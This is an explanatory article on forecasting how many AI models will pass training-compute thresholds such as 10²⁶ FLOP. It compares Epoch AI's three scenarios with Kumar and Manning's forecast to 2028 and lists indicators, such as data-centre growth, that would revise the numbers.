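Regulators who use training compute to decide which models to cover need to know how many models will pass a threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that number for notable models under three scenarios.

| Scenario | Investment in the largest training run | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
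|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Stops growing once clusters already under construction are finished | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | Grows about 3 times a year, then 20% a year after 2030 | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | Booms, then grows 30% a year | $1 trillion | 528 |

The median scenario includes a bend but puts it in 2030, at the end of the period. Until then, training compute continues to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. The conservative scenario has a much earlier bend, but Epoch AI gives no probability for it, so a reader can't combine the three scenarios into one forecast. The 80% intervals around each scenario don't solve this, because they leave out uncertainty about investment.

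Epoch AI checked its scenarios against physical limits. The early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed more electricity in 2030 than seemed plausible, so the researchers made the largest cluster cheaper. They halved its cost to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and cut it by about a third, to $200 billion, in the median one. They also asked 13 colleagues for forecasts and chose paths that roughly matched the average.

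For another input, the number of notable models released each year, the choice between a straight line and an exponential depended on the start year of the data. The line had a lower (better) BIC on data from 2010 to 2024 (59 against 71), but the exponential did better on data starting in 2000 (112 against 124). The line gives 68 models in 2030 and the exponential gives 162. Epoch AI used the exponential for its median scenario and the line for its conservative one, which is sensible because the data can't settle which is right.

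A bend in compute matters most for thresholds near the frontier. By 2028 the largest runs are well past 10²⁶ FLOP in all three scenarios, so the number of models above that level depends less on the bend than on how many models developers release and how compute is spread among them. The first models reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

Epoch AI also tested the projection on past data, and its forecasts of the yearly number of new models were off by an average of 5 two years ahead and 8.5 five years ahead. The test extended the average compute trend, so it doesn't show how well the scenarios describe a bend.

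### Kumar and Manning's forecast to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined everything into one distribution. They forecast the world's total compute for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

The forecast combines two estimates of how fast total compute grows, 6.3 times a year from past training data and 3.4 times a year from a detailed forecast of chip supply. The supply forecast gets three times the weight, giving 4.1, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is then added. This noise doesn't account for the chance of a bend, because a fall to 2 times a year would be more than four standard deviations away. Its probability would be roughly 1 in 75,000, compared with 20% a year in the worked example.

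The forecast does include one change. The share of compute that goes to training released models drops from 40% to 30% in 2027 and then stays there. This is a level shift of 0.12 OOM, not a bend.

In the forecasting model, each tenfold band of size below the largest run contains about 15 new models a year. The number of new models above a threshold each year is therefore about 15 times the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) between the threshold and the largest run. If total compute growth fell from 4.1 to 2 times a year at the start of 2027, the largest run would be 0.31 OOM smaller in 2027, and 0.62 OOM smaller in 2028, than it would be without the slowdown. That would remove about 5 new models in 2027 and 9 in 2028 from the count above every threshold well below the largest run. The last column is an illustration based on this rule, not a published result.

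| Threshold, FLOP | Median count by end of 2028 | 90% interval | Median with a bend in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 | 103 to 306 | about 151 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 | 45 to 148 | about 67 |
| 10²⁷ | 27 | 9 to 56 | about 13 |
| 10²⁸ | 3 | 0 to 8 | 0 |

The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. A severe bend lowers the forecast number of models above that threshold by only 8%, which is less than the uncertainty about which models to count. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. The same bend halves the forecast number of models above 10²⁷ FLOP.

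Kumar and Manning's appendix supports this. Changing the weights so that growth ranges from 3.7 to 4.9 times a year moves the number of models above 10²⁵ from 150 to 195, but nearly triples the number above 10²⁷, from 15 to 41. They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. In their median forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year meet it, and a bend would barely change that number unless it also changed how many developers can afford the largest runs.

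The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside the method's 90% intervals. This is limited support for the method, because the model was fitted to data from the same years and some of the intervals are wide (36 to 128 for an actual count of 54).

### Reporting the forecast and revising it

A forecast should state its parts separately, so that a reader who disagrees with one can change it. For the worked example that allows only for a slowdown, a forecaster could write: "There is a 51% chance that the current trend holds for three years, in which case training compute will grow about 91-fold. If growth slows to 2-fold a year during that time, compute will grow between 8-fold and 41-fold. The yearly chance of a slowdown is 20%." The forecaster should add the data window, the source of the 20% and the date.

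The same document should list what would change the numbers. For training compute in late 2026, these signs are worth watching:

- **The largest data centre.** According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, the largest known site in early November 2026, had the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion site should have only 3.7 million by then. If nobody builds anything bigger, growth will have slowed from 3.3 to about 2.2 times a year.
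- **Companies' own plans.** OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that 12 gigawatts would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times between 2023 and 2025.
- **Chip sales.** Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. A forecaster could decide now to raise the chance of a slowdown if sales are still weak after that generation has been shipping for a year.
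- **A year without a bend.** If the 20% came from something like one bend in five years of data, another quiet year makes it one in six, or 17%. The cut should be smaller in practice, because a bend can take two or three years to show up in the data.
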